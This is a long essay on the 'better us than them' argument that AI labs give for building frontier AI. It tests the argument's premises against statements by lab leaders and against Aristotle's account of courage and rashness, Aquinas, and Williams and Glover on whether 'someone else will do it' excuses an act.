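# "Better us than them": courage or rashness in building frontier AI

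## The argument and the people who make it

The better-us-than-them argument is that a careful developer should build dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) because less careful developers will build it if they don't. Leaders of some companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, use it to explain why they do work they themselves call hazardous. Sam Altman used a short form of it in 2015, seven months before the public launch of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers, has developed a much longer form.

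A safety-minded lab is a company that builds frontier AI and gives concern about its dangers as a reason for doing so. The label does not imply that the company is safer than its rivals or that its stated reason is the real one.

People usually put the argument in a sentence or two, which hides how many things have to be true. At full length it has six premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, probably soon.
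2. It is dangerous.
3. If this developer stopped, others would build the same thing at about the same time (the replacement claim).
4. The technology is less dangerous if this developer reaches it first (the safer-hands claim).
5. A careful developer at the frontier makes its rivals and governments more careful (the influence claim).
6. Research on AI safety needs frontier models to work on.

Conclusion: a careful developer should build frontier AI.

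Someone could accept all six premises and still think it wrong to help make something dangerous, because the premises are nearly all predictions and this objection is moral. If the replacement claim is true, a lab that builds adds little to the danger the world would have faced anyway, so even a modest benefit would justify the work. The safer-hands claim, the influence claim and the need for frontier research each offer a possible benefit, and one of them might be enough. If the replacement claim is only partly true, the lab also brings the danger forward, and the benefits have to outweigh the lost time.

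### Who has made it, and in what words

Altman's version is the barest. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation that draws on Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman also asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit and the staff getting start-up-like pay.

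The replacement claim was there from the start, and so was a version of the safer-hands claim based on who would own the result. Altman's early plans for the project, which Tech Emails also lists, gave its mission as "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". In another email in that collection, the senders say they share the worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, "could create an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). This fear of what a person might do with a working machine is different from the fear of a machine that nobody can control, and a developer could be the safer choice on one count and the worse choice on the other. The founders also had the general danger in mind. In November 2015, in an email that OpenAI has since published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before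 the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

Musk is harder to classify. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched his own company, xAI, in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that xAI's goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe". It also reported that his complaints about OpenAI included its change from a nonprofit to a "capped profit" company in 2019, the year Microsoft invested a billion dollars. Distrust of a rival's direction is in the spirit of better-us-than-them, but xAI's goal as reported does not mention danger. One press account is weak evidence of motive, and on this one xAI does not clearly count as a safety-minded lab.

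The fullest early statement of the argument came from Anthropic in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The company expected very rapid progress, feared that it would not go well, and wrote that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on "frontier" systems. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and change in sudden and unpredictable ways. The same document acknowledges the worry that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", along with the opposite worry that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The company called this a balancing act and gave no rule for deciding when one risk outweighs the other.

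By autumn 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought hard to reconcile with its professed caution, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints much of Amodei's reply. Amodei relied mainly on the influence claim. He wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised followed from the company's long-held theory that showing how to build the technology responsibly would "raise the bar for the entire industry". He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better.

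### Where each premise can give way

The first premise combines two ideas. One is that powerful AI is feasible and near, which Anthropic thought more likely than not in 2023, adding that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The other is Altman's, that nobody can prevent it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the second idea without needing to deny the first. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technology follows money and regulation changes where the money is. A reader who agrees with him might accept that AI is dangerous, and even that Anthropic is the most careful company in the field, and still conclude that careful people should work to stop it.

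The argument has its full force only if AI safety is a serious problem that a good developer can solve. This is the middle of three possibilities described in *Core Views*. If safety turns out to be easy, Anthropic wrote, the stakes of anything it does are much lower, and a careful lab is then mostly another business. If safety turns out to be close to impossible, being more careful than other developers would help little, and the company said its role would be to sound the alarm and help the world prevent the development of dangerous AI. Mowshowitz similarly says that the company looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those methods. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it should act as though it might be in the worst case until it had sufficient evidence that it was not, which, taken literally,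 is a demanding standard for a company at the frontier.

The best evidence for the replacement claim is how close together the competitors are. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that American AI companies are usually a few months or less apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is usually no more than a year. If that is right, the withdrawal of any one of them in 2026 would delay the technology by months at most. This is weaker evidence about whether the safety-minded labs should have entered in the first place, because some of the people who argue that AI would have come regardless helped to develop it. In 2019, several of Anthropic's founders worked out the "scaling laws", which showed that AI gets predictably better with size and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language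 model. Others might have found the same path soon afterwards, since the computation used for the largest models was already growing tenfold a year.

The safer-hands claim requires more than a careful company. Anthropic told Fortune (2025), during a quarrel with the chipmaker Nvidia over regulation, that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI. The argument does not need so strong a claim, but it does need the company to be enough more careful than its rivals to matter, and it needs arriving first to matter too. The second condition is harder to meet when rivals are a few months behind. A careful company that builds powerful AI in March does not prevent a careless one from building it in August, unless it does something useful with the time.

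The same difficulty arises when "them" means a country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the alternative to building as AI ending up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This seems the better objection, because the more decisive one expects the technology to be, the less obvious it is that whoever builds it first will control it.

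Even if the premise about research is true, it may not justify building. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that useful safety work on smaller models was conceivable, though it did not think that was the actual situation. Outsiders could also study frontier models that somebody else has built. Amodei's September essay proposes something close to this, with teams of independent evaluators inside each company who have the same access as employees. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of that period's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, there is now plenty to study without a more capable model, and the need for research has become a weaker reason to press on. Amodei himself uses this point to argue for a slower pace.

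### The race to the top, and trying to finish first

Anthropic has built its strategy on the influence claim. It uses the term "race to the top" for showing that responsible practice is possible, which puts pressure on rivals to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that rivals can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, that public analyses of risk improve oversight by society, and that responsible habits attract talented people. When a recruit accepts a job because of some practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and other evidence is needed to show whether rivals in fact followed.

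Amodei is explicit that he is not describing a contest to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. A developer who wants to finish first succeeds by being ahead at the decisive moment, and it hardly matters whether the others have learned anything. In a race to the top, a lab succeeds when its rivals copy its safety practices, and it has failed if it wins while they stay careless. Altman's early mission, to create the first general AI, was a finish-first strategy. Amodei's strategy for his company is a race to the top, but he makes a finish-first claim about countries when he insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The two positions in his essays can be consistent, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

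In practice the difference narrows, because Amodei thinks influence depends on position. In his reply to Calvin he wrote that the pressure on rivals is "hugely more effective" when it comes from a company at the frontier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as the stronger claim that the strategy only works from the frontier. Amodei says in a footnote to his November essay that it still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. An Anthropic comment from the autumn was blunter: "you can't do safety from second place". That comment was on Calvin's list, and it is one of the three items Amodei agreed the company could have handled better.

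The difference between "only" and "more" matters because, if a lab in second place can exert most of the influence, there is little reason to run the extra risk of leading. Amodei grants that this risk exists, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". The influence claim and the replacement claim are in tension here, because defenders who hold both must believe that rivals respond strongly to Anthropic's example on safety but hardly at all on speed. Some difference is plausible, since rivals had commercial reasons to hurry before Anthropic existed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the difference is large enough. He argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in order to race to the top as well, and so induces others to run both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he regards the "top", in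 Anthropic's sense, as still woefully inadequate.

### Where things stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on a technology they were still building. On 30 November Amodei called for laws to slow the frontier and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, after updating its most advanced ones in the preceding months. Eleven days earlier it had completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Altman and OpenAI's president,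 Greg Brockman, published a post the same day as Amodei. As NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported, they wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they pointed to the "real competitive cost" of a pause in September. Their post also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", a line that Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* after sarcastically wishing that someone could do something about the problem. The position is consistent, though the sarcasm is understandable, because somebody who believes the replacement claim will think that stopping alone achieves little and that slowing down together might achieve a lot.

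### Two readings

On the favourable reading, the people who run and staff these labs have accepted a hard responsibility that others avoid. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes a post by Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026, describing the choice as his former colleagues see it. Either they stop and "less conscientious people take their place", or they go on and "risk participating in enormous harm themselves". Those who go on risk blame, and perhaps having done something terrible, for a better outcome than they could get by refusing to take part. Amodei adds that the choice has cost money, citing the months Anthropic held back its Mythos models.

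On the other reading, they have taken a reckless and profitable course and called it duty. Karpf points out that Amodei, who is asking the industry to slow down, runs the company that is winning, and that it was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf's point doesn't require Amodei to be insincere, which is sensible, because people can sincerely believe a bad argument. Someone who already wanted to build the most interesting machine in the world, and to be rich and important for it, would find the better-us-than-them argument attractive whether or not it was sound, and might believe every word. Even without those motives, a sincere person can misjudge the danger.

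Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian governments, that "building it too fast is reckless", and that Anthropic has sought "a middle way" between the two. Almost any course lies between a more timid one and a more reckless one, so calling a course the middle way does little to justify it until one knows how large the dangers are and how much fear they deserve.

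## Aristotle on courage, rashness and their look-alikes

Amodei's phrase "a middle way" recalls Aristotle's doctrine of the mean, which holds that a virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. But Aristotle would not have accepted the phrase as a justification. He remarked that "the people who are at the extremes lay claim to the middle place", and that the coward calls the brave man rash while the rash man calls him a coward.

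### Why the mean is not a midpoint

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (trans. W. D. Ross, 1908) defines virtue as a state of character that shows itself in choices and lies in a mean "relative to us". Reason fixes the mean as a person of practical wisdom would, meaning someone who judges well what to do in a particular case. Aristotle illustrates "relative to us" with an athlete's diet. If ten pounds of food is too much for somebody and two pounds too little, it does not follow that the trainer should order six, which would be too little for the famous wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner.

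The mean depends on facts about the person and the situation, not on opinion, so a trainer can be wrong about what Milo needs. Two companies could train the same model and only one be rash, because the other had a tested way of controlling it. The mean can also lie very near one extreme. If the danger is great and nobody knows how to manage it, the courageous course might be to stop altogether, and building at half speed would then be a compromise between a sane policy and a reckless one.

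Some acts have no mean at all. Aristotle's examples include theft, murder and adultery, which nobody can do well by choosing the right woman and the right time. Anyone who puts building a machine that might kill millions of people in this class will see no point in discussing how carefully a company does it. (Whether a good enough result can ever excuse a wrong act is a separate problem, which philosophers call dirty hands.)

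The philosopher Bernard Williams thought Aristotle's doctrine of the mean was "better forgotten" because it swings between an unhelpful model and a depressing recommendation of moderation. Koehn (2012), in *The Archer and Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, quotes this verdict and offers a reading that avoids the objection, in which the mean is whatever is enough for some purpose. An archer can draw the bow too tight or too slack to hit the target, and several slightly different shots may all be good enough. On Koehn's reading, "not too fast and not too slow" means nothing until someone says what the speed is for. A pace slow enough for safety research to keep up may be quite different from one fast enough to stay ahead of rivals, and a company that calls its pace moderate may have either in mind.

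### Leaning against one's own bent

Aristotle thought the mean extremely hard to hit, and he ends Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by advising people who can't count on hitting it to steer away from the worse extreme. He quotes a line of Homer about keeping a ship clear of the surf. According to a note in another edition, Odysseus is telling his steersman to avoid the whirlpool Charybdis, which would swallow the whole crew, and to pass nearer the monster Scylla, who would eat only some of them.

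Aristotle also advises people to notice which extreme attracts them and to drag themselves the other way, as people do when straightening a bent stick. They can tell which extreme it is from what gives them pleasure and pain. They should be most careful about pleasure, because "we do not judge it impartially".

Aristotle advises people to steer away from the extreme that is further from the virtue, and to lean against their own inclinations. For soldiers the two pieces of advice usually agree. He held that cowardice is further from courage than rashness is, and since most people want to run away from a battle, most should lean towards boldness. People who build frontier AI for a living probably have the opposite inclination. The work is absorbing and well paid, colleagues admire those who do it well, and shares in the company gain value if the next model succeeds. They should therefore be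 more suspicious of the conclusion "we ought to build this" than of "we ought to wait", and in a close case should wait. A company might apply this by demanding stronger evidence of safety than its own staff think necessary, or by giving the decision to people who gain nothing from a launch.

The advice applies equally to people who are drawn to refusing. A professor known for warning about AI loses little by turning down a job at a lab, and may enjoy doing so. That person should look harder at the case for taking part.

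Leaning toward one extreme is only a second best, as Aristotle says, and this doesn't tell us how far to lean. His advice to avoid the worse extreme is even harder to apply here, because the two sides disagree about what the greater danger is. Critics of the labs think it is the loss of human control over AI. Defenders who fear that a dictatorship will get the technology first also see a catastrophe in holding back, and think either choice risks a great loss.

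### Fear and confidence

In Book 3, Aristotle describes the courageous person as someone who fears what deserves fear and stands up to it for a good reason, on the proper occasion. This person is confident only where there are grounds for confidence.

As Zavaliy (2022) notes in *What Are We Fighting For?*, this definition involves two feelings, fear and confidence, so there are several ways to go wrong. The coward has too much fear and too little confidence, while the rash person is too confident about things that really are frightening. Aristotle has no name for the person with too little fear, but says that someone who feared neither earthquakes nor waves, as people said of the Celts, would be a sort of madman.

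Aristotle treats fear and confidence as separate feelings, so a person can be very frightened and overconfident at once. The leaders of the safety-minded labs speak openly about the danger of frontier AI, but on his account they could still be rash, because rashness isn't simply a lack of fear. Someone can judge a danger correctly and still overrate their own ability to handle it.

A person can feel fear that fits the danger without struggling against it. Many modern philosophers describe courage as overcoming fear for the sake of the good. Paytas (2021) objects in *Be not afraid* that this gives too little credit to people who go into danger out of duty or love without having to overcome anything. Whether a lab leader loses sleep or seems calm is therefore poor evidence of whether they are courageous or rash.

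For Aristotle, the motive matters as much as the feelings. A courageous person acts for the sake of the noble, meaning what is admirable and worth doing for itself. Somebody who dies to escape poverty or an unhappy love is not brave, in his view, because they are running from something painful. A founder might similarly rush into a dangerous project because watching somebody else do it would be unbearable. But in the chapter that another edition titles *Of courage and the opposite vices*, Aristotle says people ought to fear disgrace, so a lab leader who dreads being responsible for a catastrophe is not a coward for that.

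The rash man is also a pretender. He wants to seem courageous, and imitates the courageous man where he can. Most rash people are a mixture of rash and cowardly. In Ross's translation, Aristotle says that they "wish for dangers beforehand but draw back when they are in them". The brave are calm beforehand and eager when the time comes to act.

An AI company could fit this description in a way that is easy to miss, because it may fear something other than the model. Suppose that in a calm year it announces that it will stop training if its models become dangerous in some specified way. When they do, stopping would mean losing customers and its lead. If fear of those losses leads it to rewrite the rule and keep building, it may look bold while doing just what the rash man does. But a company that finds its old threshold measured the wrong thing should change it, since Aristotle's courageous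 person acts "according to the merits of the situation". The two cases differ in whether the company had learned something new about the danger or only about what it would lose by keeping its promise.

### One scale, two scales or none

Scholars disagree about how fear and confidence are related in Aristotle's account of courage. Ross thought that Aristotle had combined two virtues into one. He proposed separating courage and cowardice, which concern the control of fear, from discretion and rashness, which concern the control of confidence. David Pears rejects this in *Aristotle's Analysis of Courage*. He points out that Ross treats confidence as a desire to expose oneself to risk and fear as a desire to avoid it. Those desires would lie on a single scale with only one right state, so they could not support two separate virtues.

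Pears invents a virtue called "darage" to show what Ross's picture amounts to. It is the right attitude to risk taken for its own sake, which a mountaineer or a racing driver might have. Aristotle's courageous man doesn't seek risk for its own sake. He wants to avoid wounds and death, and faces them for a further goal, such as victory, and because it is noble to do so.

For Pears, fear and confidence are different kinds of feeling. Fear is a basic desire to avoid harm. Confidence comes after a person has weighed the goal against the harm and estimated how likely each outcome is. Overconfident people take on too much danger because they misjudge the chances. He adds that a courageous person's confidence cannot rest on certainty of success, since there must be some gamble.

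This seems closer to the text than Ross's version, because Aristotle never mentions a love of danger. It is also more useful for judging companies, because outsiders can ask what a company bases its estimate of its chances on, even though they cannot see how its chief executive feels. In *Aristotle's Account of the Virtue of Courage in Nicomachean Ethics III.6-9*, Howard Curzer, who also opposes splitting courage in two, makes the related point that people can go too far in one respect and fall short in another, so there can be "rash cowards".

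A wider dispute is about whether "too much" and "too little" are the right terms. J. O. Urmson defended the doctrine of the mean in 1973. According to Martin (1994), in *An Ingenuous Account of the Doctrine of the Mean*, Urmson held that each virtue of character concerns a particular feeling, which a person can be disposed to show to the right or wrong extent. Rosalind Hursthouse attacked this view in "A False Doctrine of the Mean", arguing that people go wrong in countless ways, which need not come in opposite pairs. Her example is the "fearless phobic", who is terrified of mice, the dark and enclosed spaces but does not mind death or injury. The phobic may have as many fears as a brave person, but fears the wrong things.

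Hursthouse accepted that courage usually does fit the pattern, since cowards tend to fear more than brave people and rash people less. She thought this was only a contingent fact about courage and that Aristotle had wrongly extended the pattern to other virtues. Martin considers the reply that the phobic has three wrong fears too many and three right ones too few. He rejects it as an account of Aristotle, because the same reasoning would find an "excess" in adultery, where Aristotle denied that there was one. Groarke (2015), in *Aristotle's Contrary Psychology*, defends the doctrine by arguing that Hursthouse explains each virtue by the presence or absence of a single trait, whereas Aristotle explains it by two opposing inclinations, each a force in its own right.

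The example of the phobic is useful however this dispute is resolved. A company could be very afraid, but mainly of a rival's launch, a bad quarter or an embarrassing answer from its chatbot. Asking how frightened it is would not show that it fears the wrong things. In *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples*, Colgrove argues that the doctrine also has a practical use, because people who forget that a virtue has a vice of excess are liable to mistake that vice for the virtue. An industry that admires boldness risks mistaking rashness for courage in this way.

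### Aquinas on daring and presumption

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who took much of his ethics from Aristotle, distinguished the vices more finely. *Of Fear* lists three vices opposed to fortitude, his name for courage: fear, fearlessness (which Aristotle had left unnamed) and daring. In the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas attributes daring to presumption, which is attempting what is beyond one's power. This suggests that an overconfident lab may understand the dangers of AI well but overestimate its own abilities.

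Aquinas also says that what makes daring a vice does not depend on its effects, including the harm it does. A rash voyage is therefore still rash if everyone comes home. If a lab takes a wild gamble with a new model and nothing goes wrong, that doesn't show the decision was courageous. The years without a catastrophe so far are likewise weaker evidence of good judgement than they may seem.

The Catholic Treasury Network, summarising Aquinas, describes foolhardiness as rushing into dangers "that need not be encountered". Whether this applies to people who build frontier AI depends partly on the replacement claim, that the danger would arrive even without them. If that claim is false, they are helping to create the danger they say they are brave enough to face.

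### Five things that look like courage

Aristotle describes five dispositions that people mistake for courage. Curzer explains that the mistake is common because each disposition gets some of the relevant things right and others wrong. All five have plausible counterparts in an AI company.

Of the look-alikes Aristotle describes, the courage of citizens comes nearest to true courage. Citizens stand firm because the law punishes deserters, their neighbours would reproach them, and they want to be honoured. In Homer, Hector stays to fight because he can imagine what Polydamas would say about him. An engineer might stay in a hard job on a safety team for the same kind of reason, or a company might publish its test results because journalists and recruits think well of companies that do. Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on this respectable motive, since rivals can copy a safety practice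 to avoid looking bad without being virtuous. But people with this motive will do whatever their own circle honours, and in some circles that is building AI quickly.

Aristotle ranks troops lower if their commanders beat them for retreating or station them with trenches behind them. A company is in a similar position if it has borrowed heavily against revenue that only its next model can bring in. It will go forward whether or not it is courageous.

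Aristotle says that professional soldiers can seem courageous because of their experience. War contains many false alarms, and professionals stay calm because they recognise them. They also fight better because they have better weapons and know how to use them. But when the enemy is clearly stronger, they are the first to run, while citizen soldiers die at their posts. A similar case in AI is the engineer who has worked on several releases, heard grave warnings before each, and seen no disaster. The engineer has learned something, because some of the warnings were wrong. But that experience comes from weaker systems, and the worry about frontier AI is that the next system may differ from the last.

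Spirit, or strong passion, makes people rush at whatever has hurt them, as wounded animals do. Aristotle says that if this were courage, hungry donkeys would be brave, since blows won't drive them from their food. But he also calls spirit the most natural of the five look-alikes and says it becomes genuine courage once choice and the right motive are added. In a company, spirit would be the wish to beat a particular rival or excitement about the work. So an engineer who loves the work can still be courageous, but needs another reason for doing it.

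Aristotle says hopeful people are confident because they have often won. They think they are the strongest and can suffer nothing, and he compares them to drunks. They resemble experienced soldiers, who know something about the danger, but their own confidence rests only on past wins. A company that has so far solved every problem with more computing power and more data could easily become overconfident in the same way. It might expect the same methods to solve the problem of controlling a machine cleverer than its makers, without any evidence that the problem is of the same kind.

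Ignorance is the last of the five, and Aristotle ranks it below hopefulness because the ignorant lack even the hopeful person's belief in himself. The Argives once attacked some Spartans, thinking they were Sicyonians, and fled when they found out. Developers who think AI is harmless are similarly ignorant if they are wrong. The safety-minded labs say AI is dangerous, so they cannot be ignorant of the danger in general, but they can still be ignorant of particular dangers, such as what a new model can do when nobody is watching.

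Aristotle distinguishes most of these look-alikes from courage by how people act when a battle goes badly, since the professionals, the hopeful and the ignorant all run. That test comes too late for frontier AI, because if a lab lost its nerve after building something dangerous, the dangerous system would already exist. Judging earlier requires smaller tests, such as what a company does when caution costs it money.

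### Whose life is at risk

There is a serious objection to applying this account to AI companies at all. Aristotle's model of courage is a citizen who risks his own death in battle. If a lab's fears are justified, its work endangers everyone, including people who have never heard of it, and we don't admire people for being bold with other people's lives.

Defenders can reply that "courage" already covers more than facing personal danger. A commander may need courage to send soldiers into battle, and a surgeon may need it to begin a risky operation. They themselves risk blame, guilt and the end of a career, and facing these for a good reason is usually called moral courage. Robin Phillips, writing in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles.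 Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he risked his career by refusing to act on the warning. Phillips counts courage among the virtues Petrov showed, though most of the lives at stake were other people's.

These cases support the labs only up to a point. A patient consents to an operation, but nobody outside the AI companies has agreed to the risk in a comparable way. A commander answers to a government for the lives of soldiers who are under orders. Petrov did not create the danger he faced, and he showed courage by declining to act. The labs' best defence is that the world is like a patient who is already ill, so someone has to operate. That defence depends entirely on the replacement claim, because if the danger would not have come without the labs, they are more like a surgeon who caused the illness.

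So the reply shows that a lab leader can display courage while risking other people's lives, but not that the leader has any right to risk them. Whether the leader has that right is a question of justice, which Aristotle treats as a separate virtue, and a person could be brave and unjust in the same act.

### Boldness in a bad cause

The British philosopher Philippa Foot raised a related difficulty in her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978). She imagined someone who faces real danger in committing a sordid murder for gain, and asked whether we would happily call the murder an act of courage. She suggested that courage does not operate as a virtue in the murderer, just as a poison does not always act as a poison.

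Aristotle is stricter about what counts as courage. He notes that lust drives adulterers to many daring deeds, but he does not call these courageous, because courageous people act for a noble end. Pears leaves some room for Foot's puzzle by calling courage an "executive" virtue, which people use to pursue different goals in different cases. But on his account the courageous person also acts bravely because it is noble, and it is hard to see how a murderer could act for that reason.

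The facts about the danger and the case for the aim have to come before any claim that an act is brave or reckless. A defender who says that building frontier AI takes courage, and is therefore admirable, has assumed that the cause is good, while a critic who calls it reckless, and therefore wrong, may have assumed that it is not.

### The five questions

The five questions below are one possible reading of Aristotle, who left no checklist. The first four come from his chapters on courage, and the fifth is an addition that answers the objection about other people's lives. All five apply to people who refuse to build as well as to people who build, since refusing can be courageous, cowardly or neither.

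1. *Is the aim worthy?* A builder fails if the real aim is wealth, fame or beating a rival. A refuser's aim can be poor too. Somebody who declines only to keep a clean reputation, and gives no thought to what happens to everyone else, resembles the man who dies to get away from something painful.

2. *Does the fear fit the danger?* Builders can fear too little, or fear the wrong things, like the phobic. Refusal is cowardly here if it comes from a dread that no evidence would change, so that a modest improvement in a chatbot and a system that can design weapons seem equally terrible.

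3. *Does the confidence rest on evidence?* Rash builders trust their record, or their own cleverness, where they should have tested. Aristotle calls the coward "a despairing sort of person", and the matching fault in a refuser is to assume that nothing they could do inside a lab would help, without looking into whether it would.

4. *Does conduct under pressure match earlier words?* For a company the pressure usually comes when a promise becomes expensive. For a refuser it may come from a former employer or a lost income. Someone who leaves a lab with a vow to warn the public, and falls silent at the first lawyer's letter, has drawn back in the same way.

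5. *Who bears the danger, and did they agree to it?* A lab has to say why it may impose a risk on people it never asked. Refusing does not always keep one's hands off other people's safety, because if a careful person really could have reduced the danger, others bear the cost of the refusal, and they did not agree to that either. It is cowardice if the person knew this and stayed out mainly to avoid trouble.

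A clear failure on any one of the first four questions is enough to make "courage" the wrong word, however well the case does on the others, because Aristotle requires the right aim, the right fear and the right confidence together. He also says that people do not blame someone who strays a little from the mean, only someone who strays far, and that reasoning cannot fix in advance exactly how far is too far. That "decision rests with perception", by which he means a trained eye for the particular case.

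## Whether "someone else will do it" can justify an act

Even if someone else would build frontier AI anyway, that may not excuse building it. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about how much this kind of reason can excuse, often using a weapons scientist as their example.

### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much well-being results from it, and Bernard Williams argues against it. In one of Williams's examples, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George objects because he opposes such research. The older man replies that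 the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster. He admits in confidence that the other man's zeal alarms him, which is partly why he wants George.

The story contains both a replacement claim and a safer-hands claim, and Williams stipulates that both are true. He says a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, but he objects just as much to the reasoning. If only results matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility, and it leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for our own acts. To the utilitarian, George's opposition to these weapons is one preference among many, and George should drop it if a keener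 man would otherwise take the job. Williams replies that a person may have built his life around such a conviction. Asking him to set it aside whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

A utilitarian might try to reach the same verdict by counting George's distress against taking the job. Williams doesn't think this works, because if taking the job is best before anyone counts the distress, a utilitarian must regard the distress as a mistake and has little reason to give it weight.

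Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right, though not obviously right, that Jim should shoot. He doesn't fully explain why the two cases differ, but he asks how much it matters that the people at risk are real and present rather than hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere.

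The case for the safety-minded labs is like Jim's in some ways, since their defenders also think that taking part can make a terrible outcome less terrible. But the villagers understand the offer and are begging Jim to accept it, and nobody can say that of the public. Jim also arrived by accident. Williams admits that examples like this one leave out how the person got into the situation, and Jim's case would look different if he had spent ten years selling rifles to the captain.

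Williams also argues that if Jim refuses and the captain says "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying. Jim's refusal gives Pedro an opportunity, but Pedro is the one who shoots. The same reasoning applies to any race. If a careful lab stops and a careless one goes on to cause a disaster, most of the blame belongs to the careless one. Stopping isn't the same as causing the disaster, though this doesn't settle what the careful lab should do.

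### Where the excuse fails and where it holds

Jonathan Glover thought acts should be judged mainly by their results, so the excuse was more of a problem for him. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he points out that if it excuses a weapons scientist, it seems to excuse a hired killer or the man in charge of a gas chamber at Belsen, because somebody will always take those jobs too. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases, but he thinks it is surprisingly hard to refute.

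Glover separates people who say their act makes only a tiny difference from those who say it makes none. People in the first group are often misled by scale. A gift that saves one life does little about world hunger, but it does a great deal for the person who lives. In other cases each act really is too small for anyone to notice, as in Glover's story about a hundred bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel some guilt, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, though the whole village goes hungry again. Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, which holds that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each of them does a hundredth of it.

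In *Making No Difference* (2019), notes from a Pomona College ethics class, the teacher reports a student's doubt about whether assigning each person a share of responsibility achieves enough, because one person's share of the pollution in Los Angeles is still very small. The doubt applies less to frontier AI, where a handful of companies do most of the work, so one company's share of responsibility for a catastrophe could be a fifth or a sixth, which is a lot to answer for.

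"If I don't do it, someone else will" belongs to the other group, acts that supposedly make no difference at all. Glover does not think that asking "what if everyone did that?" refutes it. A fair version of the question has to describe the act fully, as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and the question then leaves the answer unchanged. Ignoring what other people will do can lead to much worse results, as when a country in a balance of terror disarms because everyone ought to, and is destroyed because nobody else did.

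Glover is more hopeful that side effects can refute the excuse. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do more useful work, which the other applicants may not have been looking for. Refusing on principle makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Taking the job and secretly working slowly requires years of deceit, which is hard to confine to one part of a life. Small acts can also contribute to spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

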